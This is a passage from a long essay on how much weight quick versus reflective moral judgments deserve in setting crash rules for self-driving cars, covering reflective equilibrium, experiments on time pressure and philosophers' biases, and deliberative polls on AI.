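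Even philosophers who use reflective equilibrium disagree about which judgments may enter it. The American philosopher David Lewis admitted any opinion, common or sophisticated, firm or weak, so Owen's tap would be acceptable starting material. Rawls admitted only considered judgments and discarded hesitant ones. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, objected that hesitant judgments will probably drop out during reflection, so there is no need to exclude them beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right convictions who also feels a faint, unconfident attraction to equality. If he excludes everything he is unsure of, he loses the judgments that might have led him to correct his views.

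Quick answers may even have an advantage over expert ones. A philosopher who has defended a theory for 20 years may no longer be able to judge a case independently of it, so the case can't test the theory. Alice Baderin, a political theorist whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, values the public's judgments about cases for this reason, since people who have no theory can't bend their answers to fit one.

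Answering quickly may also be less of a defect than it seems. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* refers to work by Woodward and Allman, who regard intuitive emotional reactions as harmless short-cuts. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and her hunch deserves attention because she has found out many times whether her earlier hunches were right. Owen has never had a chance to find out whether he was right about a crash, so the comparison supports quick reactions to familiar situations far better than it supports his quick answer.

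Savulescu and colleagues note that philosophers often take an intuition to gain support if people in different cultures share it, and that surveys as large as the Moral Machine can measure this in a way that wasn't possible before. How much support it gains depends on how likely people would be to agree if they were wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that sparing the young is right, and a 90% chance that most cultures will favour it if it is right. If it is wrong, and cultures form their views independently, the chance of the same agreement might be 10%. Finding agreement would then raise our confidence to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%.

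However, different cultures may be wrong for the same reason. If human beings evolved a protective feeling towards children, most cultures would probably favour the young whether or not a car should. If the chance of agreement is 80% even when the view is wrong, the same finding raises our confidence only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. Agreement across very different societies is therefore good evidence against a local explanation, such as one country's worship of youth, but poor evidence against one that applies to the whole species.

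The last argument for first answers is that reflection may add nothing except confidence. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that people feel a moral answer first and that their later reasoning is mostly rationalisation. If he is right, Marta may have spent her afternoon defending what she felt at lunchtime. This challenges premise 2, because a judgment could survive any amount of reflection if that reflection only served to defend it. But it doesn't make Owen's feeling any more reliable. If both answers come from the same gut reaction, they deserve the same trust, which may be very little.

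### Coherent and wrong

Other critics of premise 2 think that reflective equilibrium gives first answers far too much weight. The best known is the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote as saying that "it would be best to forget all about our particular moral judgments". They also quote his reason, that these judgments probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that helped some group survive in the distant past.

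In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer supports a somewhat milder view with evidence from psychology. Most people would divert a trolley from five people onto one, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that justifies both verdicts. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger is wrong because it uses him as a means to save the others. But most people would also divert the trolley onto a loop of track where a large man's body will stop it, which uses him as a means too.

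Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, tried to explain these answers rather than justify them. When his subjects judged cases of harming someone directly, as on the footbridge, brain scans showed more activity in areas associated with emotion. The minority who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer than those who disapproved, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer offers an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, violence meant hitting, strangling or clubbing someone within reach, so people developed strong feelings about that kind of violence but not about switching a train to another track. Singer sees little point in building a theory to fit both reactions, because it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago or became possible only two hundred years ago.

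He also rejects a comparison that makes reflective equilibrium attractive, in which moral judgments play the role in a moral theory that observations play in a scientific one. A scientist has to account for her observations unless she can explain how they went wrong. But a moral theory is meant to establish what we ought to do, so it could conflict with every common intuition and still be the best theory available.

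Singer calls Greene's results preliminary and accepts that brain scans alone can't prove any moral view right. He still has to explain why he trusts the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. He allows that this judgment may also be an intuition, but thinks it is a rational one that doesn't seem to be a product of evolution. He likens it to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's. The Swedish philosopher Folke Tersman has replied that many of the abstract intuitions Singer favours are also part of the Christian heritage he blames for the ones he rejects. Sandberg (2011) also examines Singer's own method in ethics while defending reflective equilibrium against him.

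Without judgments about cases, abstract principles can settle only part of Owen's problem. Sidgwick's principle rules out caring more about the girl because she is a relative. But it doesn't settle whether Owen should count people, which makes the girl and the grandmother equal, or years of life, which gives the girl far more to lose. The main theories also disagree. As Savulescu and colleagues point out, utilitarians would require us to divert the trolley from five people onto one, and some of their opponents would forbid it. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, so that each of the six has an equal chance. Somebody who has forgotten all her judgments about cases will find it hard to choose between these theories.

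A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on brain scans, is that moral judgments can fit together without being credible. Suppose a man believes that executives should be spared by cars before homeless people, treated first by hospitals, and trusted more by courts. The principle that successful people matter more fits all three judgments. He could add a dozen similar convictions and make the set more coherent without making it more credible. Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, argued more generally that nobody has given a reason to think that the beliefs a person feels sure of are the ones that deserve belief. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath take the objection further in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their case, someone could hold as a considered judgment that we are morally required to kill at random, and the standard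 method would have to include it.

Daniels answers by restricting what can count as support. In a wide equilibrium, the background theories that favour a principle must rest at least partly on something other than the judgments the principle already fits. Suppose the man defends his principle with a theory that success is a sign of merit, and his only ground for the theory is that executives obviously deserve to be saved. He has then used the same belief twice, and the theory adds no support. If he looks for independent grounds, he will have to find out how people become executives and how they become homeless, and he may have to give up the theory.

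The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon replies that critics focus too much on what goes into the process and too little on the process itself. People who follow it discover what their judgments are, learn more about them, and often change them when they see what principles would be needed to support them. The objection is much stronger against narrow equilibrium, where a person's starting views hardly change.

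Neither reply guarantees that the man will change his mind, and Scanlon doesn't claim otherwise. He says that someone can be well informed, search conscientiously for equilibrium, and still not be justified in accepting the resulting principles. That is sensible in the case of a devotee of random killing, but it means that premise 2 is false as it stands. Defenders can still claim that a judgment usually becomes better supported when its owner has tested it against principles, arguments and facts. This weaker premise supports only a weaker conclusion, that quick responses have less epistemic authority than the same people's tested judgments would have. How much less will depend on the question.

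A defender of wide equilibrium can include Singer's evolutionary argument among the things to be weighed, and it might lead us to drop our reaction to the footbridge case. Singer does not object to a method that open-minded, but he thinks it has become "close to vacuous" because it now amounts to considering everything. Scanlon concedes most of this, but argues that the method still forbids us to declare in advance that one class of judgments is already justified or that another must be left out. It therefore rules out both taking the Moral Machine's totals as a standard of right conduct and refusing to consider them.

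### What a dilemma is for

The philosophers who invented these dilemmas were not thinking about machines. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 while discussing abortion. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) explains that people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys than about abortion, so the trolley case lets them consider the underlying moral question with less prejudice. A philosopher describes a case, changes one detail, and looks for the point where people's reactions change. She then concludes only that if someone has certain intuitions, a particular principle explains them.

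Dilemmas can also refute a theory. If a theory requires a sheriff to frame an innocent man to prevent a riot, and we are sure that he mustn't, then the theory is false. As Singer observes, this doesn't show what a better theory would be like, and it works only while nobody challenges the judgment about the sheriff. In both uses, a philosopher consults the verdict on a case to learn about a principle.

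Researchers who build machines often use the verdicts differently, as a *benchmark*, a set of data with a measure of how well a program performs on it. An image-recognition program's score is the share of labelled photographs it identifies correctly. A crash-decision program's score could be how often it matches the choice most people made in the Moral Machine. LaCroix calls this use of the verdicts a category mistake. The image score measures whether the program recognises what is in the photograph, while the crash score measures how closely the program agrees with people. A company could use a high crash score to advertise its car as ethical.

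LaCroix also argues that a moral dilemma has no right answer by design. That seems too strong, because a question designed to be hard can still have a right answer, and Singer is quite sure that the footbridge case has one. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the data come without a list of right answers.

The objection also does not apply equally to everyone who uses the data. The team behind the voting program openly aimed for what society agrees on. LaCroix accepts that someone who believes there are no moral facts could reasonably aim for social acceptability, but complains that researchers often present findings about opinion as findings about ethics.

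This is a different reason to doubt quick responses, because it assumes nothing about reflection. Training a car to reproduce a million verdicts like Marta's on Lin's crash would be just as much a mistake. Her verdict is more useful to an engineer than Owen's tap only if it comes with the principle she tested it against, which the engineer can examine and apply to crashes she never considered.

### Two careful people

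During her afternoon, Marta argued with a man of 79. Suppose they continue for several weeks, with the same facts and the same engineer to question, until neither wants to revise their views any further. Marta still thinks the car should spare the girl, because everyone should have the chance to grow old. The man agreed with her at first, but has since concluded that a rule that always sacrifices the old treats their lives as worth less. He now thinks age should never decide who is spared. Each has answered the other's objections, and neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning.

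Rawls thought that even one person might reach different reflective equilibria depending on where she began and how her reflection went. The older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reflective equilibrium as an account of justification rather than truth, and two people can be justified in holding views that can't both be true.

Scanlon advises people in this position to trace the disagreement to its source. They may have started from different judgments, considered different principles, or made different adjustments, and at each point they can ask whose decision was better. Marta might discover that she had never thought about today's pensioners, who would bear the extra risk without having had the early protection. If both remain satisfied with every step, Scanlon would call the result pluralism, meaning that more than one view is equally justified. He denies that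 this makes morality relative to whoever is thinking about it.

A philosophical discussion can stop there, but the car still needs a single instruction. Although Marta has justified her view to herself, that doesn't justify it to the man of 79, who would have to cross the road in front of a car that followed it.

In his later work Rawls looked for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different moral outlooks accept the same principles for their own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as one way to make reflective equilibrium public. Marta and the man of 79 may well have such an overlap, and an engineer could in good conscience write the rules they share into a car's software. Both might agree that the car should spare a person before a dog and ignore whether the person is rich, even if they would defend these rules differently.

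Their views on age don't overlap. A compromise might help, such as a rule that favours children and otherwise ignores age, if the man could accept it without feeling outvoted on the value of his own life. If he couldn't, they would need a decision procedure that each considered fair even when it went against them, and they haven't found one in their weeks of reflection.

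## Does thinking longer improve moral judgments or only change them?

Marta and the man of 79 argued for weeks, but without knowing the right answer, we can't tell from their final views whether arguing improved either person's judgment. Psychologists who study reflection have the same problem. They can compare the answers people give after a few seconds with those they give after a few minutes, but to call the later answers better, they need a standard that doesn't assume which answer is right.

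### What improvement could mean

Suppose Marta's view at noon depends on whether the engineer says that the girl "lives" or that the grandmother "dies", but by evening the wording no longer affects it. She has overcome a framing effect, which she would herself regard as a mistake. She might also have become more consistent, giving the same answer on Monday and Thursday and treating similar crashes alike. Or her verdicts might fit the principles she accepts better than before.

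We can use these standards to find faults in a moral judgment, but not to prove that it's right. The man who thinks successful people matter more could meet them all and still be wrong.

Most experiments measure how often people give the *consequentialist* answer, not whether their judgments improve. The consequentialist answer is the one with the best outcome, usually the fewest deaths, while the *deontological* answer respects rights and duties even if more people die. Researchers count these answers to test Joshua Greene's *dual-process theory*, which holds that quick emotional reactions tend to produce deontological judgments and slower, controlled thinking tends to produce consequentialist ones. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* (2026) explains that, on this theory, people in a hurry often have no chance to calculate which option has the best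 outcome. A rise in consequentialist answers after longer thought would support the theory, but only someone who already trusts those answers more, as Singer does, would consider it an improvement.

### A few more seconds

In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) gave 67 psychology students ten dilemmas. After reading each one, half of the students had at most eight seconds to say whether the proposed act was right, and the other half had to wait three minutes before answering. In three of the dilemmas, someone had to harm a person directly as a means of saving others, for instance by throwing a passenger out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The hurried students said "no" to these 52% of the time, compared with 31% for the students who had to wait. The two groups' answers did not reliably differ on the other seven dilemmas. In a second experiment, 80 students chose their own pace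 but were told either to answer intuitively or to deliberate, and the corresponding figures were 50% and 32%.

Another 34 students spent the three minutes on a distraction and then answered intuitively. They said "no" 31% of the time, the same rate as the students who had deliberated. Suter and Hertwig suggest that these students had been thinking unconsciously, but their initial revulsion may also have worn off. Either way, they reached the "reflective" answer without consciously considering any reasons, which is a problem for anyone who values the slow answer because of the reasoning behind it.

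A larger test did not find the effect. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Some had to answer within 35 seconds, and the others had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave the consequentialist answer 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the footbridge case, 25% of the hurried group approved of pushing the stranger, compared with 15% of the delayed group, which is the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

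The 35-second limit is closer to Suter and Hertwig's eight-second limit than it looks, because their students had already spent about 27 seconds reading when the eight seconds began. A stronger objection is that the delayed group may have used most of its compulsory wait to read the story. Tinghög and colleagues did check that time pressure makes people more intuitive, but in a separate session, using a jellybean puzzle with limits of seven and 20 seconds.

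Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies varied how much time people had, while others tired them, distracted them or encouraged them to reflect. The average effect was 0.06 of a standard deviation in the direction Greene predicts, just short of statistical significance. An effect of that size would raise the share of consequentialist answers from 50% to 52% or 53%. Small experiments with unwelcome results also seemed to be missing from the published literature, and one standard correction for this moved the estimate to −0.02. When the analysis was restricted to dilemmas like the lifeboat, where Greene's theory should do best, the results still didn't support it.

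Extra time can change individual answers even when its average effect is near zero. If a minute's thought turned one person in ten towards pushing the stranger and another one in ten against it, the totals would stay the same. Most of these studies compared different groups of people, so their results wouldn't show such changes.

Outside the trolley cases, haste does seem to make some judgments worse. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), people played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both do better if they cooperate, and could then punish their partners. Under time pressure, they used punishment less for moral ends and became more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened in the game. That is a fault however much punishment a cheat deserves. Hurried answers are not especially candid either. *Rushing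 to Appear Virtuous* reports that when 1,500 Americans completed a questionnaire measuring how far people give socially desirable answers, those who had to answer quickly gave more of them.

### Self-driving cars against the clock

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) tested how time limits affect judgments about crashes modelled on the Moral Machine's. In the first of their seven studies, 807 Americans decided whether a car should kill one pedestrian or its one passenger. They had either five or 30 seconds, and had to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. Those given five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, and those given 30 did so 36.5% of the time.

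Part of this difference may come from how the researchers selected answers. The software let people overrun the timer, so the team dropped everyone in the five-second group who took more than seven seconds and everyone in the 30-second group who took less. That removed 198 people, nearly a quarter of the sample. People tend to answer slowly when a choice is close for them, so the exclusions removed hesitant people from one group and confident people from the other. This could push the slower answers towards an even split even if nobody changed their mind.

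The last study avoids this problem because the researchers enforced the limits in a Danish laboratory and excluded nobody. The 128 participants made 84 decisions each. Observers sacrificed pedestrians in 38.8% of the quick decisions and 49.6% of the slower ones, so some of the effect seems to be real.

Frank and colleagues treat the lean towards pedestrians as a bias of intuitive thinking. Someone who believes that passengers should bear the risks their car creates would say that the quick respondents had it right. The imagined roles provide a fairer test, because a person's view of the rule for all cars shouldn't depend on whether she has just pictured herself on the crossing or in the seat. The effect of role can be worked out from the published figures by taking how often "passengers" sacrificed the pedestrian and subtracting how often "pedestrians" did:

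| Crash | Gap in quick answers (points) | Gap in slower answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One passenger, car heading for the pedestrian | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| One passenger, car heading for a barrier | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Two adult passengers | 24.5 | −10.0 |
| An adult and a child as passengers | 22.9 | −6.6 |
| Mixed crashes in the Danish laboratory | 22.8 | 14.7 |

When a crash set one passenger against one pedestrian, people who had longer to think favoured their own role more. When it set two passengers against one pedestrian, the self-serving gap disappeared. The extra life may have given people an impartial reason to consider, whereas with one life on each side they had little to think about except which side they were on. The online groups were small enough that chance could move a gap by ten points. When Frank and colleagues pooled the online studies, the roles differed reliably only among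 quick answers. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the lack of a reliable difference among slower answers is partly due to shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* points out that most of Frank's participants chose to sacrifice the passenger even when they imagined themselves in the car.

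### New reasons and other people's places

Marta had an afternoon to think, but she also heard arguments. Time may be useful mainly because it lets people tell good arguments from bad ones.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested this in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). Their participants read about a brother and sister who have consensual sex, which most people condemn immediately and continue to condemn even when they run out of reasons. Each participant then read either a strong or a weak argument defending the pair, and answered either immediately or after a delay. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when people had time to reflect. Because both arguments defended the same conclusion, the experiment measured whether people responded to the quality of a reason, rather than whether they reached a view the researchers liked. Responding to better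 reasons is close to what "improvement" ought to mean, though this is only one experiment on one unusual story.

The same article reported that people became more utilitarian after solving puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. That result looks less secure, because Rehren's analysis combined studies that used these puzzles with other attempts to put people in a reflective frame of mind, and the overall effect was not distinguishable from zero.

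*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), by Karen Huang, Greene and Bazerman, tested a different approach, which gives people a new point of view. It adapted Rawls's original position to single cases. In one, a self-driving car can stay on its path and kill nine people or swerve and kill one. Participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the ten, so they would have a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law made the car swerve and a 9 in 10 chance if the law kept it on its path. They then answered the ordinary question of what the law should be, without being given any odds. People who had done the exercise were more likely to favour the law that saves the nine, and there were similar shifts in medical, charitable and trolley cases.

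*Moral Decision Making* objects that the instructions asked for a "purely self-interested perspective", so participants may simply have been improving their own odds. But the device is supposed to work that way, because a selfish person who doesn't know her place has to take everyone's interests into account. The shift also carried over to a question that no longer invited selfishness. The article's more serious objection is that exact, equal odds turn the choice into a gamble, and anyone who wants to live prefers a 1 in 10 chance of dying to a 9 in 10 chance. Rawls withheld the odds, and he thought people would then protect whoever stood to do worst instead of maximising the total. The exercise therefore makes people more impartial in one way, which someone who objects to counting lives needn't accept.

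It also doesn't help with Lin's pair, where one person dies under either rule, unless people also ask, as Owen did, how many years of life the person who dies would lose.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) discusses a proposal to apply the veil to principles for machines rather than to individual choices. One advantage is that the public can read and criticise a principle far more easily than a data set of a million choices.

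### Philosophers in the wrong order

If practice in moral reasoning improved judgments about cases, professional philosophers should show it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same moral cases in different orders. The order changed all three groups' answers by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

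Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), then tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants.

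Among all respondents, 24% of those who saw the switch case first rated pushing a man in front of the trolley and diverting it with a switch as morally equal, compared with 45% of those who saw the push case first. Neither philosophical training nor being told to reflect detectably reduced this order effect. Philosophers who specialised in ethics, and those who said they already had a stable opinion on these cases, were no less affected by the order.

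The participants also chose between two programmes for a disaster expected to kill hundreds of people. One would save a fixed number for certain, and the other offered a small chance of saving everyone. Among the philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% did when the same outcomes were described as people saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. Even philosophers who claimed expertise on this framing effect showed it.

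People who had to reflect judged pushing a man more harshly than people who did not, and they were less likely to treat the two trolley cases in a pair as equal (39% compared with 54%). Reflection here moved people away from the consequentialist view, but the arbitrary influence of the order of the cases stayed about as strong.

The order effect may come from a wish to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned the push may feel obliged to judge the switch severely too. She treats similar cases alike, as a careful person should, but she saw the push first only because of random assignment. Rawls admitted that a person's reflective equilibrium might depend on where she began, and these philosophers' answers may show how easily that can happen.

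### The defence of expertise

Before anyone had run such tests on experts, philosophers could answer findings about ordinary people with the expertise defence, which holds that trained judges should be less vulnerable to irrelevant influences. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* suggests that this may only have delayed the challenge, since the same tests are easy to run on experts. Tobia et al. explain that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. Their own research found that philosophers' intuitions were different but not better. According to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's summary, philosophers' judgments shifted about as much as other people's, but in the opposite direction, when the story made them the person acting instead of someone else.

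One reply is that the supposed biases are reasonable. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the safe programme more attractive under that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have the same effect whenever it appears, but it had less effect when people saw it second. Experts should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

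Defenders have a better case when they say that the test measured the wrong skill. Philosophers build and criticise arguments over months, and other studies have found them unusually good at evaluating arguments and at puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that a leading writer on the trolley problem would reverse her view because of the order of two questions. Their results on principles are partly consistent with this defence. In 2015, unlike in 2012, the order of the cases didn't affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. But their view of another principle did depend on whether they had read about a man being pushed or dropped through a trapdoor.

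Later evidence is slightly more favorable to experts. Horvath and Wiegmann compared ethicists with laypeople on five well-known biases and found that the ethicists were prone to some of them but had a small advantage in some cases. That advantage is too small to justify letting philosophers choose a car's rule based on their intuitions.

People who build the cars have a different kind of expertise. In *All things equal*, a 2025 interview study of why such experts keep or change their answers to trolley problems, 17 participants appealed to the number of lives. Some added that a car can predict the movements of one person better than those of a group, so steering towards the single person has a more predictable result. This is a testable fact about the machine, and Marta could not have learned it just by thinking longer on her own.

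I think the experiments give almost no support to the idea that waiting alone improves moral judgments. If the Moral Machine had made Owen wait three minutes before answering, with nothing new to read and nobody to talk to, a carmaker would have had little more reason to trust his answer. There is limited evidence that time helps people who have a good argument to consider, and better evidence that imagining oneself in everyone's place changes answers in a direction that people who value impartiality will welcome. None of the experiments let people spend an afternoon with an engineer, so Marta's kind of judgment remains largely untested.

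## What changes when ordinary citizens study and discuss the question first?

In most experiments on reflection, people got more time but had nobody to question. Governments, companies and universities have also organised events closer to Marta's afternoon, where ordinary people have information, experts to question, and other people who disagree. The organisers usually choose participants by lot or quota so that the group roughly resembles the public, and political scientists call such a group a *mini-public*. A carmaker who reads its conclusions would want to know what changed people's minds, and whether everyone who didn't take part has a reason to accept the result.

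### From the first questionnaire to the second

A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of people before and after they read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts. The aim is to estimate what the public would think about an issue if everyone had the time and means to study it. The American political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. He directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run more than 150 such polls.

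Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a poll that the lab ran in October 2023 with Meta, the owner of Facebook, on how AI chatbots should treat their users. Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States each held a separate deliberation, in these steps:

1. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people from its online panels and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. About a third, 5,476 people, said yes.
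2. The organisers assigned 3,974 of these volunteers to the deliberation and 1,502 to a control group, which answered both questionnaires but took no part in the discussions.
3. Participants received background material on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against each.
4. Over a weekend they met by video in groups of about ten. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened when someone was uncivil.
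5. Each group wrote questions for panels of competing experts, who answered them in sessions that everyone attended.
6. Participants and controls filled in the second questionnaire.

The control group is necessary because people change their answers even without deliberating, as the kidney studies found, and the news may change them too. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50% to 60% among participants and from 50% to 54% among controls. The controls gained four points without deliberating, so the best estimate of deliberation's effect is the remaining six points of the participants' gain.

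This subtraction works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Of the people invited to deliberate, 38.9% took part, while 73.8% of the controls completed the second questionnaire. People who will spend a weekend discussing chatbots probably differ from people who will only fill in another questionnaire. A random draw would have made the two groups alike at the start, but not after so many more people dropped out of one than the other. YouGov weighted both groups to match each country's population on traits such as age, gender and education, but this doesn't correct for differences in interest in the subject.

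Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the participants highly representative and the results generalisable to each country, which seems too confident. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar program less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, which looks high for the populations of four countries. This skew may not matter much, since users and non-users generally held similar views. But only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed deliberated, and the control group can't show what the rest would have thought, because the controls had volunteered too.

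The organisers needed more than ten interviews for every participant, then had to supply experts, materials and a platform for a weekend. If the small groups talked for eight hours in total, each of the 38 proposals got less than 13 minutes, or a little over a minute of speaking time for each of ten members. That is far more than Owen's four seconds but far less than the afternoon Marta spent on one question. No mini-public could work through even a thousand of the Moral Machine's dilemmas, so the organisers have to ask about rules and principles, which are also what an engineer needs.

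### A percentage or a recommendation

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of citizens chosen by lot to study an issue and write joint recommendations. It often has about 100 members, who meet over several weekends. They hear from experts and from groups with a stake in the outcome, discuss what to recommend, and then draft a text and vote on it. A *citizens' jury* is a smaller version, typically with one or two dozen people meeting over a few days.

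Suppose a deliberative poll and an assembly both consider whether a car may take age into account. The poll might find that support fell from 60% to 45% after discussion. A minister would then know what share of people favour the rule, which the Moral Machine's averages could not show. The assembly might recommend, by 72 votes to 27, that cars ignore age among adults but favour children, because a child has not yet had a chance to live. Under the recommendation, cars would favour children only when the sensors can reliably tell a child from a small adult. An engineer could work out from the recommendation, but not from the poll's percentage, how a car should treat a boy of 15 and a man of 60 and when it should stop favouring children.

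A citizens' assembly needs a text that most of its members will accept, which encourages vague wording. All 99 members might vote for "cars should treat everyone fairly" because it doesn't settle anything they disagree about. People in a deliberative poll don't have to agree, so if they are evenly split, the results show it.

Joint reasons can also contradict the members' own conclusions. Suppose three jurors agree that the rule should favour children only if the car can reliably recognise a child and a child's longer future ought to count:

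| | Can the car recognise a child? | Should a longer future count? | Should the rule favour children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror A | yes | yes | yes |
| Juror B | yes | no | no |
| Juror C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The jury will recommend favouring children if it votes on its reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but it will recommend the opposite if it votes directly on the conclusion. The chair's choice of what to put to the vote therefore decides the outcome, even though none of the jurors has made a mistake.

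Whoever writes up the discussion has a similar power. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) looks forward to software that lets tens of thousands of people deliberate at once, but warns about the programs that would summarise their comments. He imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A program might fold those 200 into a general category or drop them. In a deliberation about cars, the same could happen to 200 comments from wheelchair users explaining why they can't move out of the way quickly.

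### Polls on artificial intelligence

In the Meta forum, participants in all four countries became more positive about AI:

| Share who thought AI has a positive impact | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

These are the changes among participants, not adjusted for changes among the controls. The discussions may not have caused all of the change. Between the two questionnaires, the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, so some people may have come to see the technology more favorably by trying it.

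The other answers don't quite fit the suspicion that a technology company had paid for a weekend of advertising. Agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, and by about three or four points in Brazil and Germany. People can think better of a technology overall and still learn something unflattering about it. But participants also changed their views in a way the company would presumably welcome, becoming less inclined to agree that chatbots will make students lose the ability to think critically.

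A sponsor probably has more influence over the questions than over the answers. Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. The agenda covered how chatbots should behave, for instance whether they should seem human, remember past conversations or discuss offensive topics, but not whether a company should offer such chatbots at all. Someone who wanted no such chatbots was in the same position as Owen, who had no button for treating the two pedestrians equally. An advisory committee vetted the briefing material and supplied many of the experts. This helps guard against slanted arguments, but a committee that checks arguments for balance may not notice that a question is missing.

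*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a later poll that several companies jointly sponsored. It was a forum on AI agents, which are programs that plan and act on a user's behalf, and 503 people from the United States and India took part in November 2025. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were involved. Academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefing material, and some of the same people then served as expert panellists. Any blind spot they shared would have reached participants through both the briefing material and the panels. The lab has announced another forum in 2026 with more companies.

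Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if agents had safeguards, such as asking for the user's approval before completing an action. The lab's announcement puts no number on this openness. Still, "yes, if it asks me first" is a more useful answer to a designer than yes or no, and a survey that offers only two outcomes can't record it. (The condition wouldn't help with a crash, since nobody can approve a swerve in the second before impact.)

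Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes discussions held in October 2025 by 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on AI systems that make or support decisions about people's lives, including the use of these systems in workplaces, healthcare and housing and the legal duties of the companies that build and use them. The control groups had 273 and 67 members, respectively. The margin of error is about seven percentage points for a sample of 202 and about 14 for a sample of 52. If 55% of the Colorado group supported a proposal, a legislator there couldn't be confident that most informed Coloradans would.

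An experiment in Norway comes closer to decisions in which someone may be harmed. According to the abstract published by Stanford CDDRL, which houses the lab, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues held a deliberative poll on using AI to help decide where refugees should live, who should join a welfare-to-work programme and which prisoners should get parole. A bad parole decision keeps a harmless person in prison or releases someone who hurts a stranger. After learning about the three uses, participants were more supportive of AI overall, and a control group makes it easier to attribute the change to the event. But they were judging whether a public body should use AI for these decisions, not choosing the rule it would follow, such as how many harmless prisoners the program may keep locked up to prevent one assault.

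### Driverless cars without the crash

There have been many public discussions about driverless cars, most of them looser than deliberative polls. The British government commissioned one to inform its regulation of the vehicles. McCool (2019), in *CAV public acceptability dialogue*, reports on 158 people in five places who attended at least two of three workshops in late 2018. The participants questioned engineers, academics and officials, and some rode in a driverless pod at ten miles an hour. Recruiters described the subject only as "the future of transport" to avoid attracting mainly people with a special interest in driverless cars.

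The participants raised the crash question themselves. One participant in Leeds had seen a television programme about it and asked whether the others would choose an old person or a child. Some groups discussed such cases briefly, and many participants were uncomfortable with programming cars to put some lives ahead of others. They also recognised that people would still write the programs.

Their discomfort fits Bigman and Gray's finding that most respondents choose equal treatment when they can, but it adds little to that finding because nobody asked the participants what the car should do instead.

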